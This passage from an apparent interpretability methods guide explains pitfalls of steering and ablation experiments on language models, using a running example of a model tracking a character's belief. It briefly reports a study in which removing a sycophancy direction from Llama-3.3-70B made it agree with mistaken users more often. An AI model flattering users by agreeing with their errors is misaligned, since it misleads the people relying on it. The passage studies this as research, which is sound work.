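The margin between "Come" and "The" can miss this kind of damage because it ignores every other word. The probability of "Come" might rise relative to "The" even though the model would most likely write something meaningless. The researcher should count how often the model writes one of the two messages in full, and interpret the effect only at strengths where it nearly always does. Tiwari and colleagues applied a similar rule, and their model still answered "True" or "False" every time.

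Removing a direction can also disrupt other computation the model needs for the task. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) examined a signal for a model's failures on medical questions and found that 88% of it was shared with computation the task needed. Erasing the signal lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points. Similarly, if a model writes worse messages after the researcher removes the direction for Ana's belief, the removal may have damaged something else, so the researcher should check whether messages to Ben get worse by the same amount.

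### When an intervention changes nothing

A model can have backup pathways that supply the same information when the researcher alters one of them. In Pandey's study, replacing the shared heads' outputs with their averages affected behaviour in models of up to about 7 billion parameters, but was uninformative at 70 billion. Pandey attributes the difference to the larger model having other components that can perform the same function as those heads. Other interventions still worked at that size. For example, removing the sycophancy direction from the hidden states of Llama-3.3-70B raised agreement with mistaken users by 27 percentage points.

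A later layer can undo the researcher's change to Ana's belief at the last token by attending to "on the café, not the library" in her sentence and retrieving the original place. The researcher can prevent this by blocking attention from later tokens to that sentence after the layer of the intervention, having first checked that blocking alone doesn't change the organiser's message. Alternatively, the researcher can replace the states at her sentence and at the last token together. Prakash and colleagues found that in some middle layers, only a joint replacement like this changed Llama's answers about one character observing another.

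Steering may also fail only because a single straight direction is too simple. *Located but Not Releasable* (2026) found a site where transplanting hidden states changed a model's behaviour. The effect of steering at the same site grew steadily with strength but was never large enough. The researcher should therefore try an interchange intervention before concluding from failed steering that the model doesn't use Ana's belief. If that fails too, the researcher can check the procedure by copying the states at every token from her sentence onwards. This should change the message whatever form the belief takes, so if it doesn't, the procedure probably contains a mistake.
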